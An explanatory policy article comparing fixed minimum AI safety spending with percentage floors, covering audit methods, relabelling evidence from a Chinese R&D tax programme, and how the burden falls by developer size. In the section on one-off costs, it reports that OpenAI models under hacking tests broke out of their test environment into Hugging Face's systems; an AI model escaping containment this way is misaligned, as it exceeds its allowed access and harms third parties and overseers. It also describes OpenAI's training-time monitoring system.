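# Fixed Minimum Safety Spending and Its Uneven Burden on AI Developers

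## What a fixed safety minimum is

A fixed safety minimum is a legal requirement that every AI developer it covers devote the same amount of resources to safety each year, regardless of size. A company of forty people must meet the same minimum as a company of ten thousand. The minimum can be a sum of money, an amount of computing power, a number of staff, or a defined piece of work such as an audit.

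Safety work here means work intended to keep AI models from causing serious harm. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. They also study how to make models behave as intended, monitor them in use and guard the model files against theft. This work uses the same money, chips and engineers as making models more capable, and customers pay for capability. Developers mostly decide for themselves how to divide these resources. Over the past two years, the three leading developers have all retreated from or sidestepped safety promises they had made, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 policy statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). A legal minimum for safety spending would take part of the decision away from them.

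### Four forms of the duty

The simplest fixed safety minimum requires every covered developer to spend at least a set amount on safety each year, say $25 million. Salaries, rented chips and outside contractors all count towards the total, so the developer picks the mix.

A legislator could instead state the minimum in computing power, or "compute". Developers count compute in GPU-hours, each of which is one specialised AI chip running for one hour. Chips differ in speed, so Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest converting them all into a common unit such as the "H100-equivalent", which is based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose, for illustration, that an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour. Then $25 million buys 10 million GPU-hours, about what 1,140 of these chips deliver running day and night for a year. If the rental price halved, a $25 million minimum would buy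 20 million GPU-hours, while a minimum of 10 million GPU-hours would cost only $12.5 million.

A staff minimum would require, for example, fifty full-time safety researchers, which also comes to $25 million a year if each costs $500,000 in total. Headcount is a weak measure of effort because researchers without chips cannot run large experiments. It also leaves out research done by AI systems, which is large enough that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists it among three things the company wants to track publicly.

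The last form is a set task, such as commissioning an annual audit, publishing a safety plan, or reporting serious incidents within a certain number of hours. The law specifies the work, and the market determines its price. Much of the price is a fixed cost, meaning one that stays the same whatever the firm's size, because a company needs one safety plan whether it has one product or thirty. Some of it is a variable cost, which rises with activity, since auditors will charge more to examine twenty models than one. A set task is therefore only approximately a fixed minimum, and how closely it approximates one depends on the task.

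If a minimum is set in money, compute or staff, somebody has to decide what counts as safety work. Minimums that require set tasks mostly avoid this problem. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried instead to define the work that makes models more capable. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to match what improves capabilities, and they would rather err by counting doubtful work as capabilities work. If a safety minimum followed the same rule, developers would get no credit for doubtful work.

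### The running example

Three hypothetical developers each face a fixed safety minimum, F, of $25 million a year. The development budget, B, is what a developer spends in a year on building AI models, including compute and staff. It is $20 billion for the large developer, $1 billion for the medium one and $50 million for the small one. The relative burden is F/B, which is 0.125 percent for the large developer, 2.5 percent for the medium one and 50 percent for the small one.

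Real companies fall inside this range. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. B excludes serving costs, so Anthropic's development budget was between $4.1 billion and $7 billion, depending on how much of the remaining $2.9 billion went to staff who build models. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares, are much smaller. MiniMax spent $190 million on research compute and all staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $255 million in the first half. Those are annual rates of roughly $250 million and $510 million, which put both companies between the small and the medium developer.

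B also depends on which spending is counted. For Anthropic, counting total spending instead of development spending would raise B from at most $7 billion to $9.7 billion and lower the relative burden by more than a quarter, with no change in what the company does.

A fixed minimum differs from two other ways of requiring safety effort. Under the fixed minimum, the medium developer owes $25 million this year and would still owe $25 million next year if its budget doubled. A percentage floor sets the duty as a share of the developer's own budget or compute. A floor of 2.5 percent could also require $25 million of the medium developer's $1 billion budget, but it would require $50 million if the budget doubled. An outcome requirement names a safety result without setting how much the developer must spend. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group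 that forecasts AI development, includes such a requirement. Outside assessors would estimate the danger each company's operations pose, and the company would have to keep its existential risk, roughly the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI, below 1 percent a month. The medium developer might satisfy that rule for very little if its models are weak, or spend half its budget and still fail. Under the fixed minimum and the percentage floor, it complies by spending the required amount, even if the spending achieves nothing.

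### Training compute and coverage thresholds

A fixed minimum also needs a rule about who must meet it. A coverage threshold is the size or level of activity above which a legal duty applies. For advanced AI, legislators have often defined it by training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model.

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one elementary calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimals. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer's software runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP for each parameter and each token, about two for running the token through the model and four for working out the adjustment:

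training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a one followed by 26 zeros. (FLOP is a total, like kilometres driven. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed.)

The figure of 10²⁶ matters because California used it in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. In a California Legislature analysis of the bill, a supporter describes the companies above that line as spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models. A rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. Each GPU-hour then yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so 10²⁶ FLOP takes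 about 70 million GPU-hours, or $175 million at $2.50 an hour. The small developer in the example, with $50 million a year for everything, could not pay for such a run, but the medium one could.

A safety law can use FLOP both in a compute threshold, which determines which developers are covered, and in a compute minimum, which would set how much computing a covered developer must devote to safety. A coverage threshold does not have to use FLOP. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for regulating the company instead of the model, with yearly spending on AI research or compute as a possible trigger. Some proposals combine model and company criteria. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 plan would cover developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that also met a test of revenue or research spending.

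### What exists today

People who want a required level of safety effort have nearly always asked for a share of spending. In October 2023, researchers including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use, according to Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023). VentureBeat reported that the researchers wanted safety funding comparable to capabilities funding.

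The AI Futures Project published the most detailed recent version in August 2026, alongside its risk limit. It would have frontier companies use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety research with published code and results, or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. Another 70 percent would go to serving customers, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable.

The publication requirement is there because a regulator cannot reliably tell safety research from capabilities research. An auditor can check whether a company has published its work, and a company that spent the reserved compute on capabilities would be funding research that its competitors got free. The minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and rise once the arrangement seemed to work. The group concedes that companies might keep their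 best code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the research less useful. It also says the whole set of ideas came from about a week of brainstorming, so the 25 percent is better read as an initial proposal than as an estimate of what safety requires.

A second proposal of 25 percent appeared in November 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, by the pseudonymous ptd (2026), ties the share to a capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. Companies would commit to the 25 percent by the time models reach 205, and to more as capability rises further. The number comes from nuclear power, where ptd finds that 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost often goes to safety. The analogy is loose because reactor builders incur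 that cost in meeting technical safety rules. The percentage is therefore a by-product of something closer to an outcome requirement, and a legislator can't infer from it what quota to set for a different industry.

Either version would be a large change. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026. Comparing that figure directly with the AI Futures Project's 25 percent understates the gap, because the 25 percent is a share of all of a company's compute, including what serves customers, while Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute alone.

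Related work also uses shares. Larsen and Dean would cap capabilities research at about 15 percent of compute, rather than set a minimum for safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models how a developer should divide its compute between capabilities, safety and customers. The simple rules he tests hold each use at a constant share.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) think tank, describes the frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws assign set tasks. New York, for instance, requires a covered developer to register with the state, publish its safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The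 tasks are the same for the smallest and largest covered companies, so these laws already act as mild fixed minimums, with a cost that depends on how thoroughly a company does the work. No enacted law sets an outcome requirement, and ARI notes that none requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

Nobody appears to have proposed a flat dollar or compute minimum for all frontier developers. The AI Futures Project comes closest. Its catalogue of possible policies lists "an absolute minimum or maximum" as one mechanism and safety compute as one possible target. Combining the two would give a fixed compute minimum, but the group does not develop the idea or suggest a number.

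Some voluntary pledges are for flat amounts. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reported that Nvidia has promised British AI safety researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. That pledge binds no other company. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured by then to safety work over several years. This minimum is a fixed quantity, even though it is stated as a percentage, because it is a share of what the company had secured by one date. It does not grow when the company buys more chips.

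The $25 million minimum is therefore hypothetical, but the fixed tasks required by state law are like it in that they don't depend on the developer's size. Three questions about such a requirement remain open. The first is who bears the cost, when the same sum is half of one developer's budget and an eighth of one percent of another's. The second is whether it stops new developers from entering the field. The third is whether, after the largest companies have grown for a few years, it still makes them do anything they would not have done anyway.

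## How a fixed amount is checked

A fixed minimum constrains a developer only if an outsider can check how much the developer spent on safety. Checking a fixed minimum is simpler than checking a percentage floor, because the auditor doesn't have to determine the total budget.

### Auditing the $25 million minimum

No law sets a flat spending minimum, so no official audit procedure exists, but ordinary financial auditing already has most of the methods needed. During the year, the medium developer, with its $1 billion budget, keeps a list of the spending it wants to count. Each entry gives the amount, date, recipient and project, with a sentence or two on the harm the project addresses. It also cites evidence: payroll records and timesheets for a researcher, an invoice and a job log for rented chips, a contract and a finished report for an outside testing firm. Suppose the list totals $31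 million, with $14 million for 28 researchers, $12 million for 4.8 million GPU-hours and $5 million for contractors.

The auditor can check a sample of entries instead of reading them all. A common method is to draw individual dollars at random from the total and examine the entry each one belongs to, which makes a $2 million invoice twenty times as likely to be selected as a $100,000 one. For each dollar drawn, the auditor checks that the developer paid it, that the payment falls in the right year, that no other company has claimed the same work, and that the work qualifies.

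Suppose the auditor draws 40 dollars and rejects four. A tenth of the sample has failed, but a sample that small could easily understate the share of bad entries. The auditor can be 95 percent confident only that no more than about 21 percent of the list is bad, which leaves a little over $24 million, just short of the required minimum. The auditor therefore keeps drawing. After 200 draws and 20 rejections, the upper limit on bad entries falls to about 14 percent, so at least $26.6 million qualifies and the audit can stop. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the true figure is $27 million or $30 million, or what else the company spent that year.

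A developer that misses the minimum takes longer to audit, because the auditor may have to check the whole list before concluding that it falls short. The auditor still does not need to look for safety work missing from the list, because the developer had every reason to include it.

These checks depend on access to the company's records. Published statements would probably be a poor substitute. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, and could directly verify 21 percent of them using only the information released alongside each claim. The study did not test spending figures, but a published safety total with no invoices behind it would have the same weakness.

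### Why a share is harder to audit

A developer that must spend a minimum percentage of its budget on safety can cheat by overstating its safety spending or understating its budget. An auditor can check for overstated safety spending by testing the items the company lists, but checking for an understated budget requires looking for spending the company has not shown.

Suppose the medium developer faces a floor of 2.5 percent, spends $20 million on safety, and leaves a fifth of its budget out of the accounts it gives the auditor.

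| | True budget | Budget understated by 20 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development budget | $1 billion | $800 million |
| Safety spending | $20 million | $20 million |
| Safety share | 2.0 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Percentage floor of 2.5 percent | Fails | Passes |
| Fixed minimum of $25 million | Fails | Fails |

If the floor is a share s of the budget B and the developer hides a fraction u of B, its required spending falls from sB to s(1 − u)B. If the large developer hides 20 percent of its budget, its required spending under the 2.5 percent floor falls by 20 percent, from $500 million to $400 million a year. A fixed duty of $25 million stays the same however much of its budget a developer hides.

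The developer may not even have to lie. It could move training runs into a foreign subsidiary, or have a cloud company that owns part of it run experiments on the cloud company's own account and share the results. It could also move costs between years. A developer that buys $600 million of chips might book the whole cost at once or spread it over four years at $150 million a year, and the choice changes this year's budget by $450 million. (Timing matters a little under a fixed minimum too, since a developer could prepay next year's safety contracts to pass this year. But it would then have that much less to count next year.)

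*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives a real example of a narrow count shrinking a total. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the direct cost of developing its V3 model at less than $6 million. That figure left out the unreported cost of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used as a teacher for V3.

Casper and colleagues propose rules to close such gaps. Developers should count everything they spend on a model's technical development, including data preparation and abandoned training runs. Companies in a formal partnership should count as one developer. Developers may use estimates where exact records don't exist, for instance when they query another company's model and can't see how much compute that took. They should also produce an itemised report that justifies each estimate and exemption to an auditor.

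These rules are meant for deciding whether a model crosses a legal threshold, but a percentage floor would need nearly all of them to determine the budget. It would also need rules for salaries, which these exclude. A fixed minimum needs the itemised report only for the spending that the developer claims.

### Checking a minimum set in compute

If the minimum is 10 million GPU-hours instead of $25 million, the auditor works from computer logs. In their plan for verifying a cap on capabilities research, Larsen and Dean propose that a company record every job that runs on its chips, with the GPU-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the company would also record the code, the datasets and any further jobs or AI agents the job launched. For work serving customers, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed back into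 training.

The company then converts the hours into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Anything that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. The company separately estimates how much of its compute sat idle as spares, during breakdowns or in new racks not yet in use. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute, other research takes 4 percent, 7 percent is idle, and most of the rest serves customers.

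The company would publish these figures, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that an outside auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with projects that use more compute more likely to be chosen. The auditor would verify the disclosure.

Larsen and Dean don't think this basic version would work against companies with a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could keep the error at around 6 percent even with such companies. That figure is an estimate for a system nobody has built, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

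An error of 6 percent might be tolerable for a cap on capabilities research, but it would be far too large for calculating safety compute by subtraction. If the error is 6 percent of all the company's compute, it exceeds the 4 percent that goes to non-capabilities research in their example. Suppose the large developer spends $12 billion on compute, or 4.8 billion GPU-hours at $2.50 each. Six percent of that is 288 million GPU-hours, about 29 times the fixed minimum of 10 million, so the auditor would have to examine the claimed 10 million hours directly.

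*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) splits verifying an allocation into two parts: confirming that the compute an auditor can see follows the claimed allocation, and confirming that the company has no hidden compute. A cap on capabilities research needs both, since a company could run the forbidden work on chips the auditor doesn't know about. A fixed minimum needs only the first, because hidden chips don't help a company reach it.

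An audit of a fixed compute minimum could therefore skip the inventory of every chip, the logs of customer use, the estimate of idle time and the classification of any job the developer doesn't claim. It would still need logs, conversion to a common unit, sampled projects and an outside auditor, but only for the claimed hours, which are about 0.2 percent of the large developer's total. The developer would also reveal much less about how it divides its compute, so it might resist the audit less.

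### Deciding what counts as safety work

Auditors can increasingly confirm from outside what kind of computing a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a current-sensing coil to record a chip's power supply for 23.4 hours while the chip sat idle, trained models or answered queries. A statistical model fitted only to recordings of idling and query-answering flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows containing training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. The method depends on an honest initial recording, because an operator who secretly ran training during it could hide more training later without setting off an alarm.

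Even a perfect sensor of this kind would not identify safety work, because it could not distinguish a training run that teaches a model to refuse requests for weapons advice from one that teaches it to sell insurance. Somebody has to look at the code and data and judge what each run is for.

Casper and colleagues name some activities that they think serve only to reduce risks, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training models to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Plenty of other work is harder to classify. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Protecting the model files from theft keeps them from both criminals and competitors.

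If a safety minimum used Larsen and Dean's strict rule, it would exclude the work on following instructions and push developers towards research with no commercial use. A looser rule would let a developer meet much of the minimum with ordinary product development.

Westover and Sheffield want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way even when companies reframe their work. If theirs proves too hard to apply, they would consider counting narrow safety work as capabilities work too. That might be acceptable for a cap on capabilities research, but under the same rule almost nothing would count toward a safety minimum. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. A spending minimum can't do that, because fifty salaries are enough to reach $25 million with hardly any compute.

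The boundary matters because developers can meet a minimum by relabelling existing spending as safety spending, without changing what they do. Casper and colleagues would make developers justify any claim that an activity only reduces risk, since companies sometimes present capabilities work as safety work, a practice known as "safetywashing". Their accounting rules give developers a reason to relabel other work, because genuine safety work is exempt from the total that decides whether a model is covered. If a law combined this exemption with a fixed minimum, each relabelled dollar would both count towards the minimum and lower the total.

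### How Chinese firms relabelled research spending

There is no direct evidence on how much AI developers would relabel other spending as safety spending, but a Chinese tax programme gives some idea of how firms respond when a government rewards spending in a loosely defined category. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a programme called InnoCom, which from 2008 cut the income tax rate for qualifying firms from 25 to 15 percent. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development (R&D), set at 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones. It also had to meet conditions on its staff and products and pass a special audit.

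The researchers had tax records for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. An unusually large number of firms reported R&D at or just above the share they needed. To find out whether the research was real, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese firms record R&D under administrative expenses, along with costs like office salaries and business travel. If a firm relabels some office costs as research, its reported R&D goes up and its other administrative expenses go down by the same amount.

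The researchers found that other administrative expenses dropped right at the qualifying line in all three size groups. Among large firms, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D those firms needed to report. The drop disappeared when the researchers tested each group against the other groups' lines, so it is hard to attribute to anything except the tax rule.

The drop alone doesn't measure relabelling, because the firms that chose to qualify differed from those that didn't. So Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm weighs the cost of real research against the risk of being caught relabelling, and fitted it to data for large firms, which did more than 80 percent of the R&D. They estimate that 24.2 percent of reported R&D was relabelled on average, ranging from 4.3 percent for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. Some of the drop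 could reflect better bookkeeping or a real shift of money into research, but when they assumed that these explained a quarter of the drop, their other estimates hardly changed.

The programme also led the median firm that responded to it to increase its real R&D by 16.4 percent. If AI developers behaved like the average firm in the study, about $6 million of a $25 million minimum would be relabelled spending and $19 million would be real. This is only a rough guide, since the Chinese manufacturers were seeking a tax cut and AI developers would be avoiding a penalty.

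A fixed minimum removes the need to measure a developer's budget, but evidence from China weakens the case for it. InnoCom required firms to spend a share of their sales on research, so firms could have qualified by understating their sales, but Chen and colleagues found no sign that they did. The tax authority held invoices from the firms' customers and suppliers, and managers may have wanted high sales because their superiors judged them on sales. A percentage floor for AI might be similarly hard to cheat if developers spent most of their budgets on renting chips, because the rental companies would have invoices too. Cheating would be easier where developers own their data centres or divide staff time between building models and other work. The cheating in China was in the research figure, and a fixed minimum would still require measuring the equivalent figure for AI, safety spending.

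### Whether large developers can relabel more easily

A large developer has more work that might pass as safety work than a small one does. Suppose 5 percent of every developer's budget goes to activities that a sympathetic auditor could count as safety work or not, and a developer tries to meet the entire spending requirement by relabelling them.

| Developer | Ambiguous work | Portion needed for a $25 million minimum | Portion needed for a 2.5 percent floor |
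| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | $1 billion | 2.5 percent | 50 percent |
| Medium | $50 million | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Small | $2.5 million | Not enough | 50 percent |

Every developer would have to relabel half its ambiguous work to meet the percentage floor, but the large developer could meet the fixed minimum by relabeling only the most convincing fortieth. It could also pad its list. If it claimed $100 million, the auditor could reject 70 percent and the developer would still pass. A regulator could discourage padding by fining developers for rejected entries, or by failing any list with too many of them.

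The large developer may have little reason to pass off ordinary engineering as safety work. If it gave safety the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic estimated for itself in July 2026, it would already be spending $720 million of its $12 billion compute bill that way, many times the minimum. The small developer has the strongest motive, since complying honestly would take half its budget, but it would have to mislabel so much engineering that an auditor could hardly miss it.

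The temptation to relabel is probably greatest for the medium developer. If it does $15 million of real safety work, it can reach the required $25 million by relabelling a fifth of its ambiguous work, which saves it $10 million in new spending. Relabelled work would then make up 40 percent of the total, close to the share among the heaviest relabellers in China. The Chinese estimates also suggest that a small overstatement costs little, but that the cost rises quickly as the false portion grows.

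In the Chinese data, relabelling did not increase steadily with firm size. The drop in other expenses equalled about 23 percent of the R&D that small firms needed to report, 33 percent for medium firms and 26 percent for large ones. But InnoCom's requirement grew with a firm's sales, as a percentage floor would, so these data can't show what firms would do if they all owed the same sum.

Chen and colleagues also argue that a government can make relabelling more costly by concentrating its audits on fewer firms. If the minimum covered only a handful of frontier developers, the regulator could afford to hire people who understand the research and have them read the code and results behind each sampled entry, as well as the invoice.

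## Why the same amount weighs more on a smaller developer

The $25 million minimum is 0.125 percent of the large developer's budget and 50 percent of the small one's. If none of the three can raise more money, the large developer has $19.975 billion left for everything else, the medium one $975 million and the small one $25 million. The medium developer started with 20 times the small developer's budget and now has 39 times as much to spend on making models more capable.

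The loss changes what the small developer can build. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that much compute costs about $37 million. The small developer could pay for it with a $50 million budget and have a little left for staff, but not with $25 million.

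Safety spending that a developer would do anyway counts towards the minimum, which makes the burden even more uneven. A developer that already spends S on safety needs only F − S more, or nothing if S is larger than F. Suppose all three already spend 1 percent of their budgets on safety. The large developer's $200 million is eight times the minimum. The medium developer spends $10 million and needs another $15 million, or 1.5 percent of its budget. The small developer spends $500,000 and needs another $24.5 million, which is still 49 percent of its budget.

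### When one amount can suit everyone

A legislator might try to fix this by choosing a better number than $25 million. Suppose the legislator wants the minimum to be at least a share x of the largest developer's budget, so that it has some effect there, and at most a share y of the smallest developer's budget, so that the smallest can bear it. Then F has to satisfy

x × B(largest) ≤ F ≤ y × B(smallest)

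Such an F exists only if the lower limit is no higher than the upper one. Rearranging gives

B(largest) / B(smallest) ≤ y / x

If the minimum must be at least 10 percent of the largest developer's budget (x) and at most 30 percent of the smallest developer's (y), the largest budget can be at most three times the smallest. In the running example it is 400 times the smallest, so the minimum would have to be at least $2 billion to meet the first condition and at most $15 million to meet the second.

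The legislator could give up one of the two aims. To keep the small developer's burden at 30 percent of its budget, the legislator would have to set the minimum at 0.075 percent of the large developer's budget. A minimum of 10 percent of the large developer's budget would be 40 times the small developer's entire budget.

A single minimum can work for companies of similar size. MiniMax and Z.ai, at roughly $250 million and $510 million a year, differ by a factor of about two, so any minimum between $51 million and $75 million would meet both conditions. Adding Anthropic, at $4.1 billion or more, raises the ratio between the largest and smallest to at least 16, and no minimum works for all three.

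A legislator could also sort developers into size bands and set an amount for each. If no band may span more than a factor of three, covering budgets from $50 million to $20 billion takes six bands, because that range spans a factor of 400 and five bands cover at most 3⁵, or 243. Six amounts that rise with the budget are close to a percentage floor, and the auditor would again have to measure budgets, at least well enough to put each developer in the right band.

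### Which safety costs grow with the developer

The condition above takes x and y as given. What share of its budget a developer needs to spend on safety depends partly on how much of the work has a fixed cost. Call the fixed cost a, and let b be the variable cost per dollar of development budget:

safety cost = a + b × B

share of budget = a/B + b

For a very small developer, a/B makes up most of the share. As the budget grows, a/B shrinks towards zero and the share approaches b.

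Several kinds of safety work are mostly fixed costs. A basic audit is one, and so is the safety framework, the document that sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A developer also needs baseline security, such as strict control over who can copy the model files, as soon as it has one model worth stealing. Testing for dangerous abilities takes a core team of specialists in fields like biology and computer security, and a small developer can't shrink that team in proportion to its size.

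Monitoring belongs mostly in b because its cost grows with the amount of work monitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that watches models as they work during training and testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference (running a model to produce output) that it monitors. The figure varies substantially between workloads, and monitoring's share of the company's total compute is much smaller. At 20 percent, a developer with $10 million of monitored work would pay about $2 million for monitoring, and one with $1 billion would pay about $200 million. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026)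 reports that OpenAI does not plan to bill its customers for the extra compute.

Even monitoring has some fixed costs. Engineers have to build the detectors, and somebody has to be on call at all hours, because OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. Many smaller developers would avoid these costs under OpenAI's rule, which applies only to models above a certain capability level.

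Some costs come all at once. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The same bill would be 8 to 30 percent of the small developer's annual budget and at most 0.075 percent of the large one's. The small developer's bill might be lower, though, because it would probably have fewer logs to search.

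Suppose, for illustration, that adequate safety work costs a fixed $5 million plus 2 percent of a developer's budget.

| Developer | Cost of adequate safety work | Share of budget | Fixed minimum | Floor of 2.5 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | $405 million | 2.0 percent | $25 million | $500 million |
| Medium | $25 million | 2.5 percent | $25 million | $25 million |
| Small | $6 million | 12 percent | $25 million | $1.25 million |

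The fixed minimum exactly matches what the medium developer needs. It makes the small developer spend about four times what the work costs and requires only a sixteenth of what the large developer needs. The percentage floor comes much closer to the large developer's needs but requires too little of the small one, because it leaves out the $5 million that every developer needs to get started. A small developer should probably spend a larger share of its budget on safety than a large one, but far less than 400 times the share.

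### What the 17 percent figure covers

Cost estimates for the EU's AI Act give some idea of how real compliance costs divide between a and b. The best-known estimate is that compliance adds 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026), for example, cites it as "up to 17%" of a system's total expense.

The 17.22 percent figure comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission ordered before proposing the law. They listed the tasks a company would need to do to meet five requirements, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. They estimated the time for each task from standard German government tables, and the total came to about 343 hours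 a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Adding a fifth of a staff member's time, outside security testing and some extra data brought the total to €29,277. They then divided this by €170,000, their assumed cost of developing an average AI system.

That calculation can't show whether small firms pay proportionally more. To scale the estimate up to the whole European market, Renda and colleagues treated €170,000 as one "AI unit" and counted a €340,000 system as two units with twice the compliance cost. This method assumes that a is zero, so the compliance cost is 17 percent for every system, whatever its size.

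The 17 percent figure also applies more narrowly than people often assume. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* publicised an estimate from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the estimate had apparently applied 17 percent to all AI investment. The main requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the study assumed to be 10 percent of the total. Only a company that did not already meet any of the requirements would pay the full 17 percent. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and experience to reduce the cost by around 36 percent by 2025, to about 11 percent.

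The two sides also disagreed about small firms. Mueller put the cost for a small or medium-sized business with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS replied that its study had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, a formal set of procedures for checking a company's work, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company that already has such a system avoids much of this. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Mueller defended counting the cost, while Commission staff called that misleading because most companies making AI systems already have a quality management system. But Renda and colleagues thought smaller firms were less likely to have one, so the cost that the Commission left out would fall mainly on them.

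Renda and colleagues did allow for fixed costs in a separate calculation for small firms. They started from one expert's estimate for a company with 100 staff and no quality system. They treated about half of the set-up and auditing costs as fixed and let the rest rise with the number of staff. Yearly oversight and the annual audit were entirely fixed. Applying their formula to a firm with ten staff as well gives these figures for one product in its first year:

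| Staff | First-year cost | Cost per worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | €177,000 to €252,000 | €17,700 to €25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000 to €401,000 | €2,600 to €4,000 |

Doubling the staff from 50 to 100 raises the cost by only about a quarter. The researchers assumed the even split rather than measuring it, so the rate at which cost rises with staff is a guess. They also expected the gap between small and large firms to become very small in the long run as competition drove down prices. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues for changes to the Act, puts the initial cost for a firm of 50 higher, at €320,000 to €600,000.

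None of these firms resembles a frontier developer. The small developer in the running example spends about 250 times the value of an AI unit every year. The Future Society's memo is closer, because it estimates the cost of complying with a strict draft of the Act for general-purpose models like GPT-4. It counts extra internal testing, outside testing, and documentation with a quality system. Internal testing takes five people three months for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. Documentation and the quality system cost a flat €360,000.

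| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34 percent |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42 percent |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07 percent |

Investment in the largest model is 33 times that in the smallest, but the compliance cost is only 1.7 times as high. As a share of investment, the cost is therefore 19 times as high for the smallest model as for the largest. The percentages are probably too low, because the memo counts the full price of reusable chips as investment and leaves testing that developers already did out of the compliance cost. The Future Society was also campaigning for stricter rules at the time.

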